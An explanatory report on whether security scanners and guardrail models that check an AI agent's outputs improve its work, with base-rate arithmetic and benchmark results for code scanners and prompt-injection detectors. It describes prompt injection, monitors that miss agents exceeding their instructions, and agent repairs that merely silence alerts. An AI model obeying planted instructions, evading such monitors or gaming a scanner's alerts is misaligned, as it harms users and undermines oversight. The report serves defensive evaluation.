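# Do AI Agents Benefit from Tools That Check Their Own Outputs for Threats?

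## How an agent checks its own work with a scanner

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over several steps, using the result of each step to decide the next. It can edit files, run commands, install packages, query a database or send a message. Any of these actions can do harm. For example, the agent may write code that an attacker can exploit, or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page. One precaution is to give the agent a scanner, a tool that examines an output or a planned action and reports whether it looks dangerous. If the report goes back to the agent that produced the work, the arrangement is a self-check. Companies already sell such tools, but the evidence on whether they improve an agent's work is mixed and dates mostly from 2025 and 2026.

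### Tool calls and the text a model reads

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages. The agent parses the request, retrieves relevant information, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result, and reflects on its own output before finishing or repeating the loop. Simple agents skip some of these stages. An agent can check its own work before execution, while it can still prevent harm, or during reflection, when it has a draft to examine.

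The agent runs a scanner through a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The model writes this text, and the surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and appends the output to the transcript. The model then generates its next text from the whole transcript, which also includes the user's request and everything else the agent has read. The scan result affects the agent only as part of this input, and nothing in the mechanism compels the model to act on it.

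Designers can choose where in the model's input to put an alert (a scanner's report that something is dangerous). In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran a scanner each time a model completed a line of code. When the scanner raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged code and inserted the scanner's message, either as a comment in the program or in a section at the end of the user's message. The model then continued from there. They also tested PromSec, an earlier method in which the scanner scores successive versions of a program and determines when to stop. The model never receives the scanner's report in PromSec, so it isn't checking its own work.

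### One pass through the loop

Semgrep, whose program of the same name inspects source code for risky patterns, built a server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside tools. Through the server, an agent can call `security_check` to scan code for vulnerabilities, `semgrep_scan` to scan it with a chosen set of rules, or another tool that accepts rules the user has written. The example call in the documentation passes a file's name and contents and prints the result. The program has over 5,000 rules and is deterministic, so the same code and rules yield the same findings each time. Sonar's *About the MCP Server* describes a comparable set of tools for the SonarQube code-quality product, and Datadog's *MCP Server* describes another, still in preview.

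Suppose a user asks an agent for a small web application that looks up customers by number.

1. The agent writes the file. One line builds a database query by pasting in whatever number the visitor typed.
2. A scan runs, either because the agent calls the tool (an optional check) or because the surrounding software scans every new file (an enforced check).
3. An alert comes back: user input reaches a database query unprotected. A visitor could type database commands in place of a number and perhaps retrieve every customer's record. This attack is known as SQL injection.
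4. The agent rewrites the line so that the number travels separately from the query and the database treats it purely as data.
5. The scan runs again on the new version and finds nothing.

Semgrep's *Automatically secure the code your agents ship* shows almost exactly this exchange for a payments application. The example is a vendor's illustration of the intended behaviour and includes no data on how often agents do this.

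The same application might trigger another alert because Semgrep has a rule against configuring a server to accept connections from other machines. If the application has to serve outside visitors, the task requires that setting, and the agent should keep it and proceed. The agent therefore has to compare each alert with the task, which the scanner cannot do because it has only the code.

Semgrep has changed its account of who decides whether to act on a scanner's findings. Its documentation for the beta version of its server described a loop in which the programming environment regenerates code until no findings remain or the user says to ignore them. That loop could revise code endlessly, or damage it, to satisfy a mistaken alert. According to the current documentation, a product called Guardian prompts the agent to regenerate the code but lets the agent decide whether to do so, which means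 the agent could ignore a correct alert.

### What scanners examine and how they work

Code is only one of the things an agent produces, and the threats differ with the object.

| What the scanner examines | Typical threat | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Injection flaws, unsafe functions, passwords left in the file | Static analysis, fixed rules |
| Packages the agent wants to install | Malicious packages, including ones whose names imitate a popular package or match a name that models tend to invent | Lookup in a database of known threats |
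| Commands | Deleting files, changing permissions, contacting an unknown server | Fixed rules, guardrail model |
| Outgoing messages | Leaked private data, fraud | Fixed rules, guardrail model |
| Text read from outside | Prompt injection: planted text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions | Guardrail model |

Scanning text from outside is strictly an input check, because the agent did not produce that text. The table includes it because the same products often check both inputs and outputs, and because planted text is a common cause of dangerous actions later in the loop.

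The simplest method is a set of fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands or a pattern that matches the shape of a secret key. Such rules are fast and predictable but catch only what their author foresaw. A static analyser examines program code in more depth without running it. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, converts a program into a tree of its grammatical parts and checks the tree. Semgrep matches patterns that follow the syntax of the code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces how data moves between functions, which can expose flaws that no single line reveals. Lunghi and colleagues note that this takes too long to repeat after every line. Pattern-based analysers have no rule for a missing permission check or a mistake in business logic, because such errors have no characteristic wording.

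A guardrail model is a separate model that judges whether an input, output or action is safe. It can handle ordinary language better than rules can, but its verdicts are less predictable, and an attacker can also write text aimed at it. The simplest option is to have the agent's own model review what it has just done. This needs no extra software, but the review has the same blind spots as the model and may suffer from self-attribution bias, a tendency to judge an action as safer when the model believes the action is its own.

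### Informing, blocking and offering an exit

A scanner that reports to the agent adds the flagged line, the rule it matched and the reason to the transcript. A silent filter blocks the dangerous output or action and returns nothing to the agent. This can protect the user, but the agent learns nothing that would help it do the task safely, and it may simply retry. Many products both block and report. Semgrep's Guardian blocks code that violates a policy and also returns the finding, so an improvement in the final code could come from the block, the explanation or both.

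An exit option gives the agent a safe action to take, such as stopping, but no information about the threat. Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture* tested one against attacks that use structured data formats to push a model into harmful tool calls. When the model had only dangerous tools, it avoided the harmful action in 80.0% of trials. Adding a neutral tool raised the figure to 81.3%, and adding a tool explicitly labelled as safe raised it to 98.7%, even though that tool did not detect threats. Zenity's *Safe Harbor* explains the result by saying that an agent may register that something is wrong and still have no safe action available.

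The result has clear limits. Zenity is a security vendor, the effect varied greatly between models, and nobody tested attackers who knew about the exit. In one configuration with several tools, about 20% of harmless cases also ended in the safe tool. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) provides independent support. It found that allowing agents to quit, with explicit instructions to do so, improved safety substantially with little loss of helpfulness. Most agents it tested showed a "compulsion to act" that only specific instructions overcame. Both findings complicate claims about scanners, because installing one may also lead the agent to treat stopping as acceptable. A trial that compares agents with and without a scanner cannot separate that effect from the value of the alerts.

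### Why a scan might help

The case for a self-check is that checking a task differs from doing it. A model writing an application has to satisfy many requirements at once, while a scanner tests for a few known dangers every time. An alert also gives the location of the suspected problem. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models can correct errors once given their location but have more difficulty finding them.

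In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again, without outside help. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Accuracy rose only when the experimenters used the known correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which brought GPT-4 to 97.5% on the mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, and so made correct answers wrong while trying to fix mistakes.

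*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let models check their answers with outside tools. The model wrote an answer, queried a search engine or ran a program, read the results, wrote a critique and revised. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search, but only to 55.2% when the model generated its own evidence. The tool added little on school mathematics problems, where ChatGPT rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with feedback from a program interpreter and to 77.0% without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on another mathematics set with or without the tool. Outside checking seems to have helped most where the tool supplied facts that the model lacked.

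Later work has weakened the claim that models cannot correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of openly available models corrected them within the same response. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the gains from unaided revision depended on the task. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning and knowledge tests, that figure reached 13.25%. The strongest models gained less. The study did not test code writing.

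Some of the measured gains may come from better formatting rather than corrected answers. Chen and colleagues point out that an automatic marker scores an answer as wrong if it cannot extract it from the text, so a second attempt can raise the score just by being readable. They separated this effect from actual corrections in models of up to 12 billion parameters and, in a smaller check, in two much larger ones. The larger models' scores rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable. The same formatting problem can produce an apparent loss, which is a reason to treat the older negative results with some care too.

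These studies still support using an outside scanner, though the case for one is narrower than it was in 2023. A current model can often check a result that has an explicit test. Security seldom has one, because it depends on inputs that an attacker will choose and on how someone deploys the program, so a tool with its own rules has more to add there. Huang and colleagues also objected that some apparent gains from feedback came from instructions that the first prompt had left out, and this objection applies to scanners too. In a writing task with required words, a better first prompt scored 81.8, and a round of self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. If an alert only reminds the agent to keep user input out of its queries, a sentence in the first prompt might have the same effect.

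### Measuring a scanner

Suppose an agent writes 20 small programs, and 8 of them are insecure. The scanner flags 5 programs, of which 4 are insecure and 1 is harmless, a false alarm. Its recall, the share of real threats that it flags, is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real threat, is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

To know that 8 programs are insecure, we need a security oracle, an independent test of whether an output is secure. The scanner under study can't serve as its own oracle, because it would count the 4 flaws it missed as secure code. Lunghi and colleagues used security tests for one set of tasks, live attacks on the running application for another, and a language model as judge for the third. Oracles also make errors. When two software engineers labelled 50 programs to validate that judge, they agreed with each other on only 66% of them, and the judge's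 labels matched each engineer's slightly more often than that.

Security alone is also a poor measure of success, because a program that does nothing can still be secure. Researchers therefore report a combined rate, the share of tasks where the result both works and is secure. If 9 of the 12 secure programs in the example also do what the user asked, the combined rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%.

### The decisions a builder faces

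Anyone adding a self-check has to first estimate how much it could help, since an alert is worth little where threats are rare or the scanner misses most of them. They then have to decide what to scan, at which point in the agent's loop, and whether to make the check optional or enforced. An optional check depends on the agent calling the scanner, while an enforced check delays every action it covers, though Semgrep reports that 95% of its Guardian scans take under five seconds.

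The builder must then decide whether an alert blocks the action or only informs the agent, whether the agent may overrule it, and whether the agent has a safe way to stop. If a model does the judging, the builder must also choose between the agent's own model and a separate one. Before deployment, the builder must consider attackers, because anyone who can influence a trusted scanner's reports can influence the agent, and must decide which alerts should reach a person. The trial comes last, but the builder must choose the security oracle before switching the scanner on, in order to record how well the agent performs without the scanner.

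## How much a scanner's alert is worth

Estimating the benefit of a self-check starts with three numbers: the base rate (the share of the agent's outputs that are dangerous), the scanner's recall (the share of dangerous outputs it flags), and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs it flags). Together they determine what share of alerts are correct, which can be low even when the scanner looks accurate.

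### The chance that an alert is true

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are dangerous. Its scanner catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

1. There are 100 dangerous actions and 9,900 harmless ones.
2. The scanner flags 90 of the dangerous actions.
3. It also flags 5% of the harmless actions, which is 495.
4. The agent receives 585 alerts, and 90 of them, or about 15%, are true.

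In general, with base rate p, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

chance that an alert is true = p·r / (p·r + (1−p)·f)

Most alerts are false here because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Catching every dangerous action would raise the share of true alerts to only about 17%. To make half of them true, the builder would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%.

An alert still raises the chance of danger from 1% to 15%, and a clean scan lowers it to about 0.1%. An alert multiplies the odds of danger by r/f, the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which is 18 here. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and an alert doesn't change the odds.

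Published precision figures often come from test sets in which threats are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on a set where 87% of the runs had failed, and precision was at least 97%. At one setting, the detector caught 63.2% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of successful ones. At those same rates, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Because precision depends on how common threats are, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor behaviour, reports it at a chosen deployment base rate.

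### Scanners on code that models wrote

Lunghi and colleagues measured how well a scanner's alerts identify insecure programs on three sets of Python tasks. They chose sets that differ in how closely alerts match real insecurity.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks aimed at the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous types of software weakness. Each task has a set of security tests for judging solutions. Static analysers seldom flag the solutions.

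Each BaxBench task is to write the server side of a web application. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file. The oracle attacks each application while it runs, and the application counts as insecure if at least one attack succeeds. The most frequent alert on BaxBench is Semgrep's warning that an application accepts connections from other machines, but the tasks require applications to accept them.

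RiskyPy has 73 tasks covering 18 types of weakness. It includes only tasks that a small model could solve and for which Semgrep or Bandit flagged a stronger model's solution, which makes it the most favourable set for a scanner. The oracle is a language model that judges whether the program has a vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. Two engineers checked this judge, and on the 33 programs where they agreed with each other, it matched their label in 84.9% of cases.

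Three models wrote programs without a scanner's help. The researchers then ran Semgrep and Bandit on the results, counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert, and compared the flags with the oracle's verdicts. They included only programs that worked. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
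|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 6% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 75% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 36% |
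| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 31% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 70% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71% |

On BaxBench, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced 166 working applications, of which 68 were insecure and 98 withstood every attack. The scanners flagged 22 of the insecure applications, a recall of 32.4%, and 35 of the others, a false-alarm rate of about 36%. An alert therefore gave no reason to suspect a program, since 38.6% of the 57 flagged applications were insecure, against 41.0% of all working applications.

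On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 93.8% of the insecure programs (their recall), but they also flagged about 86% of the secure ones. An alert raised the chance that a program was insecure only from 45.5% to 47.6%. A tool that flagged every program would have had a recall of 100% and given the agent no information. Only 22 programs passed the scans, but a clean scan was more informative than an alert, since just 6 of those programs were insecure.

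On SecEvalPlus the scanners flagged few programs, with a recall of 4.2% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The ratio of recall to false-alarm rate is better than on the other benchmarks, but it is based on only 12 flagged programs, 3 of them secure. A clean scan was almost no evidence that a program was secure, because 61.5% of the unflagged programs were insecure, compared with 62.0% of all working programs.

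Multiplying the base rate by recall gives a quick upper limit on the gain. If DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had repaired every insecure program that the scanners flagged, it would have fixed 2.6% of its working programs on SecEvalPlus, 13.3% on BaxBench and 42.7% on RiskyPy. These limits are generous because a flagged program can have a second flaw that the scanner missed, and an alert counts as true even if it concerns a harmless line in a program that is insecure for another reason. The oracles are incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may point to real weaknesses that no test or attack exposed.

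Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, found alerts more informative when people labelled the programs. Reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task targeted, and found 39% vulnerable. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 32%. When only alerts raised by both tools were counted, precision rose to 76% and recall fell to 30%.

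All of these precision figures would be lower in a project where flaws are rarer. If 5% of programs were vulnerable and CodeQL's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 67% to about 14%.

### Detectors of planted instructions and dangerous actions

Prompt-injection detectors are small guardrail models that screen text before an agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running an agent. The resulting emails, bank records and customer orders contained no attacks, so every alert on them was false. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and counted how many of the altered outputs each detector caught.

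The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default setting. The recall columns use a setting that limits false alarms to 1%.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks with a false alarm, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
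| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

False alarms accumulate over a task. AgentDojo's tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, so a detector that flagged 30% of harmless outputs interrupted more than two thirds of the tasks. PIGuard, for example, flagged a bank's confirmation that it had updated a password.

If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, about 45% of Horizon-Labs' alerts at the stricter setting would be real attacks, based on its recall on AgentDojo. For PIGuard, 2% would be. PIGuard did catch 95.1% of attacks on another benchmark, BIPIA, at the same false-alarm rate, but its training data included full BIPIA inputs. Liu concluded that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. The recall figures are upper limits because the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to any particular detector.

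A builder can measure the false-alarm rate more easily than recall, because doing so requires only ordinary outputs from the agent. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one of the two agent benchmarks also tended to raise many on the other. Recall was less consistent, and a detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench.

High recall alone is a poor guide for prompt injection scanners, as it is for code scanners. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested three guardrail models on documents retrieved for a language model. Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of attacks but also flagged 69.0% of harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety model, caught 43.7% of attacks and flagged 45.9% of harmless texts, so its alerts were not evidence of an attack. A ProtectAI detector did much better, catching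 88.8% of attacks and flagging 7.0% of harmless texts. But a ProtectAI model did badly in Liu's tests, which is another reason to test a detector on the text it will scan.

Similar problems arise when a detector examines what the agent did. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors on records of finished agent sessions. The alerts came too late to change an action, but the base-rate calculation is the same. In eleven earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. It flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each true alert.

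The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless session. With the same 2% base rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult. A vendor's false-alarm rate may therefore be lower than the actual rate for an agent whose legitimate work often looks suspicious, such as one that administers servers.

Much lower false-alarm rates are possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an enforced check in the company's coding agent. A guardrail model first quickly classifies each risky action, then reasons at length about those it flagged. The quick stage missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary actions. With both stages, the miss rate rose to 17% and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%. If 1% of actions were dangerous, adding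 the second stage would raise the share of true alerts from about 10% to 68%. That improvement would probably justify the additional missed cases in most settings.

These are the vendor's own figures, and the miss rate comes from only 52 actions. The sample includes only actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the check blocked 19.0% of unauthorised actions and 19.8% of authorised ones. The summary is second-hand and the tasks were unusually hard, so it is weak evidence about normal use. But it suggests that a scanner with few false alarms in routine work can still become uninformative when it is unclear what the user has authorised.

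### From accuracy to net benefit

A true alert has value only if the agent acts on it correctly, and a false alarm matters only if it causes harm. A rough formula for the net benefit of scanning one output is:

net benefit = p·r·s·L − (1−p)·f·d·C − p·(1−r)·q·L − k

The formula is this report's own illustration, and the values below are hypothetical. Losses and costs can be in any unit, such as dollars or minutes of work, as long as both use the same one.

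| Symbol | Meaning | Depends mainly on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate of dangerous outputs | Agent and its tasks | 0.01 |
| r | Recall | Scanner | 0.9 |
| f | False-alarm rate | Scanner | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of one scan | Scanner | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that a true alert leads to a successful repair | Agent | 0.7 |
| d | Chance that a false alarm leads to damage | Agent | 0.25 |
| C | Cost of that damage | Deployment | 100 |
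| L | Loss avoided by removing a threat | Deployment | 1,000 or 100 |
| q | Added chance that a missed threat passes because a clean scan relaxed other checks | Reviewers and other safeguards | 0.5 |

When L is 1,000, successful repairs add 6.3 per output. False alarms subtract about 1.2, threats missed because people trusted a clean scan subtract 0.5, and scanning subtracts 0.5, leaving a net benefit of about 4.1. When L is 100, repairs add only 0.63, while the losses from false alarms and scanning stay the same, so the net result is about −1.2. The scanner breaks even when L is about 300, so it could be worth using on an agent that moves money but not on one that drafts internal notes.

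With the 83% recall (r) and 0.4% false-alarm rate (f) that Anthropic reported, and everything else unchanged, the result at L = 100 rises from −1.2 to −0.1. At L = 1,000 it rises only from +4.1 to +4.4, because the lower recall offsets part of the gain from fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms matters most when the possible loss is modest.

The agent and the software that handles the alert together determine s and d. If the agent repaired only 30% of the threats the scanner flagged, the net benefit at L = 1,000 would fall from +4.1 to about +0.5 with the same scanner. If the software stops the task after every alert, as Liu assumed in counting interrupted tasks, every false alarm ends a task. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, according to Anthropic. That design reduces both d and C without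 making the scanner more accurate.

The value of q can't exceed the share of threats that the other checks would have caught, because a clean scan can only weaken a check that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, q would be at most 0.136. If q is 0.5, the reviewers would have caught at least half of the threats unaided, so some of the scanner's repairs would have prevented losses that the reviewers would have prevented anyway. If that halves the value of the repairs, the result at L = 1,000 drops from +4.1 to about +0.9.

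The formula assumes that outputs are independent and rates are fixed, so it is too simple for an agent that repeats a mistake or learns to avoid an alert. We can also only guess s and d until someone observes how the agent responds to alerts. These values can differ greatly between models. The best alert-based method that Lunghi and colleagues tried significantly improved DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs on RiskyPy, but no method significantly improved those of either Qwen model.

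## Whether scanning makes agent-written code more secure

Lunghi and colleagues tested how often alerts lead to working repairs by having three models write the same programs with and without a scanner's help. Only DeepSeek-V4.1-flash improved significantly, and it did almost as well when it reviewed its own code without a scanner.

### How the alert reaches the model

Lunghi and colleagues compared five methods with a baseline in which the model simply wrote the program. They designed two of the methods, Comment and Steering, which return alerts line by line as the model writes. Both use Semgrep with 225 security rules.

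Under Comment, the model writes a short note before each block of code, describing what it will do next. When Semgrep flags a line, the model goes back to the last note before that line, where the software inserts a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and includes Semgrep's message.

Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds an alert to the user's message with the rule's name, the type of weakness, Semgrep's message and a recommended fix. A different model, GPT-5.2, wrote one recommendation for each rule before the experiment. The model is prompted to follow a recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes back, the software deletes the whole program, because an early choice such as importing a particular package can lead the model to repeat the mistake. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with the scanner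 off.

The other three methods come from earlier research and revise finished programs. In FDSP, the model receives a report from Bandit, puts it into words, proposes several fixes and rewrites the program with each one until Bandit raises no alert. Lunghi and colleagues also ran FDSP with Semgrep instead of Bandit. In PromSec, the model is not given the report. A separate neural network alters a graph of the program's structure, the language model rewrites the code to match, and Bandit counts the types of weakness that remain.

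In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own program without a scanner until it finds no more problems. It serves as the control because revision might improve the program even if a scanner's alerts don't help.

### Results by model

The table gives the combined rates on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to a scanner. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the baseline.

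| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| Self-Refine (no scanner) | 63.5%* | 31.5% | 25.6% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Steering | 64.4%* | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2%* | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 61.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 1.4%* | 11.4%* |

DeepSeek-V4.1-flash attempted the 73 tasks three times each, producing 219 programs. About 115 of them worked and were secure at baseline, compared with about 141 with Steering, 145 with FDSP and 139 with Self-Refine. Steering therefore beat Self-Refine, the control, by about two programs. The researchers tested each method only against the baseline, so they didn't establish that a scanner adds anything to a second look at the code. They also didn't include a baseline that asked for secure code in the first prompt,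 which might have produced some of the same gain with almost no extra effort.

However, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2% with Steering and to 77.6% with FDSP. The share that both worked and were secure still rose, because more of the working programs were secure. With Steering, about 78% of them were, compared with 55% at baseline.

The Comment method gave DeepSeek only Semgrep's message, and DeepSeek's combined rate fell, though not significantly. The Steering method also supplied a fix recommended by another model, so some of its advantage may come from that advice rather than the scan. The two methods also put the alert in different places, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the advice.

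Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs judged secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B followed the same pattern. PromSec harmed functionality the most, leaving only 1.4% of the smaller model's programs working.

On SecEvalPlus, where scanners seldom raise an alert, DeepSeek's combined rate rose from 31.4% to 34.8% with Steering and to 34.3% with Comment. Neither change was significant. Steering's rise amounts to about 14 programs, but the scanners had flagged only 9 of the working but insecure baseline programs, so at least part of the rise probably has another cause, such as random variation between runs.

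On BaxBench, every significant change was for the worse. DeepSeek's combined rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6% with Steering, to 24.6% with FDSP using Semgrep and to 2.4% with FDSP using Bandit. FDSP with Bandit also reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 10.3% to zero. The main reason was that an alert flagged a network setting that the tasks required, and the models changed it. Steering would look beneficial if only successful attacks were counted, because the share of DeepSeek's applications that were compromised fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. However, more of the applications had stopped working and therefore couldn't be attacked.

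### What the methods cost

Comment and Steering use few output tokens (the units of text a model produces) because a rollback regenerates only part of a program. Lunghi and colleagues counted all output tokens, including any that the software later deleted.

| Method | Output tokens, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Comment and Steering | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 1.3 to 8.5 |
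| FDSP with Bandit | 1.9 to 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 1.0 to 18.3 |
| PromSec | 4.7 to 24.1 |

The ranges cover all three models and benchmarks. The count leaves out input tokens, and including them would widen the gap because the iterative methods resend the program with every call.

For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, each additional program that worked and was secure took an average of about 2,600 extra output tokens with Steering, 29,000 with FDSP and 70,000 with Self-Refine. Self-Refine came close to Steering in quality but needed far more computation. This is the study's best argument for the scanner, but it applies to one model on one favourable benchmark.

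Steering did less well on speed. DeepSeek took about 2 seconds to write a RiskyPy program unaided and about 19 seconds with Steering, because the software ran Semgrep after every line and restarted the request after every alert. FDSP took about 16 seconds. Scanning each file only after it was finished would avoid much of that delay, but the model would then have to revise a complete program instead of a few lines.

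### Which repairs succeed

To see what happened after individual alerts, Lunghi and colleagues compared each final program written under Steering with the baseline program for the same task. For each rule that had interrupted the program, they assigned one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Solved | The baseline program was insecure. The new one works, is secure and no longer triggers the rule. |
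| Broke | The baseline program worked and the new one doesn't. |
| Silenced | The new program works and no longer triggers the rule, but it is still insecure. |
| Did nothing | The new program still triggers the rule, or the baseline program was already secure. |
| Already broken | The baseline program didn't work. |

Of DeepSeek's 354 such cases, 64 were classed as Solved, 32 as Broke, 28 as Silenced and 220 as Did nothing. Qwen2.5-72B had 15 Solved and 51 Broke out of 320 cases, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had 1 Solved and 24 Broke out of 106.

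Some cases labeled "Did nothing" involved damage. The definitions were applied in order, starting with that one, so it includes secure programs that the model broke in response to a false alarm and broken programs that still trigger the rule. DeepSeek had only 32 Broke cases across all three benchmarks, but its number of working programs fell by about 76 on BaxBench and RiskyPy alone. The combined rates given earlier don't have this problem, because they count every program that stopped working.

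Each case gets the verdict for the whole program, so a model can correctly repair the flagged line and still be labeled "Silenced" because of an unrelated flaw elsewhere. The label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model hid the weakness.

The outcomes differed greatly between rules, as the following counts show.

| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
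|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broke (of 99) | 0 solved, 2 broke (of 33) | 9 solved, 6 broke (of 99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 21 solved, 0 broke (of 33) | 0 solved, 6 broke (of 19) | 2 solved, 23 broke (of 63) |
| `pickle`, which can run code while loading data | 7 solved, 2 broke (of 12) | 1 solved, 4 broke (of 6) | 3 solved, 6 broke (of 14) |
| A command passed to the system shell as text | 4 solved, 5 broke (of 45) | 0 solved, 5 broke (of 18) | 1 solved, 3 broke (of 48) |

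XML is a common format for structured data, and Python's standard XML parser is vulnerable to maliciously built files. The `defusedxml` package provides a safer parser that programs can call in nearly the same way, so a model can fix the vulnerability by changing only the import and perhaps a few calls.

Removing `eval` is harder. A calculator program might pass whatever the user types to `eval`, which computes "2 + 3" but would also run a command to delete files. To remove `eval` safely, the model has to write code that reads numbers and operators, applies the order of operations and rejects everything else. The Qwen models often deleted the dangerous call but then failed to build a working replacement, while DeepSeek usually succeeded.

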